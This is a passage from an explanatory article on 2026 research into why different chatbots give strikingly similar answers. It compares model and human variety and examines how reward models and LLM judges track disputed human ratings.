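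In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues revised their paper. They now call the two clusters "two visually prominent regions" of the chart and describe the comparison with unrelated prompts as "not a matched baseline". They kept their main conclusion, that different models often produce strikingly similar answers.

### Would people be any more varied?

Comparing time to a river is also one of the oldest human metaphors, so a chatbot that uses it may only be copying its training text. Neither paper compares the chatbots with people who answered the same prompts. The critics tried to collect human answers for three prompts, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

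Several other studies from 2026 do include people. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compares six models with people at writing maths problems and commenting on students' essays. The models' maths problems scored 41% to 112% higher for similarity than the human ones, and their essay comments 27% to 50% higher. The gap for comments widened to between 48% and 59% when the researchers masked superficial differences, so the models had apparently varied those details more than the advice itself.

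The models' comments were also narrower in content. Corrections made up 56% of them, compared with 25% of the human comments, and commands appeared in 73%, compared with 47%. Questions and descriptions of a reader's reaction were less common than in the human comments. A narrower set of comments isn't necessarily worse, since a teacher could reasonably want corrections, but a student who gets mostly corrections and commands from a chatbot will miss some kinds of help that human readers give.

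*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes a similar result from Wenger and Kenett, who gave models and people standard creativity tests. The models' answers were considerably more alike than people's, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the answers' structure. This supports Jiang and colleagues' claim more directly than their own baseline does, because people and models did the same tasks.

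People don't always give more varied answers than models. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two on word association and two sentence-completion tasks of the kind that market researchers use. People used the widest spread of words in both sentence tasks, but a Gemini 2.5 model with a high temperature used a wider spread than people in word association. People were only average on another measure, how much a few repeated words dominated the answers. With the right settings, a model can therefore match people's variety, at least for single words, but the spread of words doesn't measure how useful they are to a market researcher.

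*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) helps answer whether chatbots are alike only because they all learned from people. Models rated social emotions on a scale from 1 to 6 while playing people from different cultures. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.72 with each other but only 0.47 with those of real people. If each model had simply imitated people and made its own separate errors, two models would have a correlation of about 0.22 (0.47 × 0.47). The actual correlation is so much higher that the models must share something beyond what they have in common with those participants. It could be a shared bias from training, or a difference between the participants and the people whose writing the models learned from. However, two of the models' ratings of friendly feelings varied at least as much as people's when the models played people from Mexico or Chile.

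All of these comparisons depend on which people the models are measured against. Fifty answers from one chatbot will look repetitive next to answers from 50 people, but so might 50 answers from one person. A large group of people is still the right comparison for judging how chatbots affect public writing, because one chatbot may answer the same request for all of them.

### When raters disagree

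The second half of *Artificial Hivemind* has had less attention but bears more directly on preference testing. Jiang and colleagues wanted to know how well automatic scores match people's opinions when a request has no single right answer. They chose 50 prompts and 15 varied answers to each, and had 25 people rate the quality of each answer from 1 to 5, for 18,750 ratings in total. They also collected 12,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, again from 25 people per pair. The 2,296 participants often disagreed about which answer was better.

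Most preference datasets have only a few raters for each answer, and an average of even 25 ratings can hide a lot. Suppose 25 people rate three jokes:

| Joke | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25 fours | 4.0 |
| B | 15 fives, 10 twos | 3.8 |
| C | 20 fours, 5 threes | 3.8 |

B and C have the same average score, although 15 people gave B the highest possible rating and nobody gave it to C. A has a higher average than either. If a reward model learned these averages perfectly and β, the weight of the KL penalty, were 0.05, RLHF would multiply the odds of A relative to B by about 55. Most of the raters would then almost never see the joke they liked best. A pairwise vote would protect B here, but votes can remove other answers that a large group loves, as the earlier voting example showed.

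Jiang and colleagues compared the average human rating of each answer with three kinds of automatic score: the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the answer, the scores from six reward models, and the ratings from LLM judges. They used rank correlations, which are 1 if two sets of scores put the answers in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They then repeated the comparison for the answers that people disagreed about most, using six measures of disagreement. The table gives the results for all 750 answers and for the 30 most disputed according to three of those measures.

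| Automatic score | All answers | Most disputed, by entropy | By share outside the majority | By chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | 0.361 | −0.108 | 0.114 | 0.268 |
| Reward models | 0.330 | −0.073 | 0.378 | 0.208 |
| LLM judges | 0.305 | 0.070 | 0.188 | 0.316 |

Entropy is highest when raters are spread evenly across all five ratings. For high-entropy answers, the automatic scores were almost unrelated to people's average ratings. The researchers concluded that reward models and LLM judges match human ratings least well where people disagree, and they found the same pattern in the pairwise comparisons.

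The other columns make this conclusion less certain. When the researchers measured disagreement by how many people gave a rating other than the most common one, the reward models did slightly better on the disputed answers than on the full set. The LLM judges did no worse by the chance-corrected measure. With only 30 answers, each correlation also has a margin of error of nearly 0.4.

Part of the drop is probably arithmetic. If raters divide evenly between all five ratings, the average has to be 3, so the answers with the highest entropy have averages near the middle of the scale. Any score is less likely to rank answers correctly when their averages hardly differ. Averages are also noisier when people disagree. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.26, as they did for one of the answers about linear graphs, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.25.

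Jiang and colleagues' other main result, that automatic scores do worse when answers are of similar quality, has the same weakness. In one version, they kept the 40% of answers whose average ratings were closest together, and the reward models' correlation fell from 0.330 to 0.096. If the averages follow a bell curve, keeping the middle 40% cuts their standard deviation by about 70%, so a reward model that was just as accurate as before would have a correlation of about 0.10. When they instead chose similar answers within each prompt, which presumably kept the differences between prompts, the correlation stayed between 0.278 and 0.332.

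The practical problem is the same whatever caused the drop. A reward model still scores some answers higher than others when people like them about equally, and those differences have little to do with what people think. Training a chatbot on these scores can make it strongly favor one answer. Jiang and colleagues give this as their reason for using average ratings, since they wanted reward models to give similar scores to equally good answers.

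The correlations for the full set are also low enough to be a concern. One reward model had a correlation of 0.462, but another had only 0.084. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.434 for overall ratings and 0.331 for ratings of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The test may be somewhat unfair to reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so their scores for different prompts need not be on one scale.

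The simplest score, the probability of the text, did better on average than the reward models or the judges. This fits typicality bias, but a preference for clear writing could again explain it.

### What neither paper tests

Neither the original study nor the re-examination shows that preference ratings cause chatbots to give the same answers. Jiang and colleagues studied finished models and say they didn't establish why the answers converge. They mention shared training data and memorization as possible causes and plan to test base models. They also didn't train a chatbot with any of the reward models whose scores they examined, so they can't say how much variety training on those scores would remove.

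Chatbots from different companies could become alike without any human ratings. Their base models learn from much of the same text, and developers often train one chatbot on another's answers. In the Olmo 3 study, answers had already lost much of their variety before preference training began. To separate these causes, researchers would need to give the same prompts to several companies' models at each stage of training and see when answers from different companies become more similar.

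The two groups also disagreed about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues originally argued that developers needed to change how they train models, because most answers had stayed similar under min-p sampling. The critics replied that no one had shown that min-p increases variety, so its failure was weak evidence against other methods that need no retraining. They tried five new wordings of the metaphor request, including one in which they told the model it was a poet known for startling images. All five raised variety on most of the critics' measures. The most common idea fell from 48% of the answers that Claude could classify to about 35% under the most effective wordings.

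The number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, though, and Claude could classify far fewer of the answers. The critics didn't measure quality, so some of the new metaphors may have been startling but made little sense. In their October revision, Jiang and colleagues describe changes to training as one part of a "multifaceted approach".
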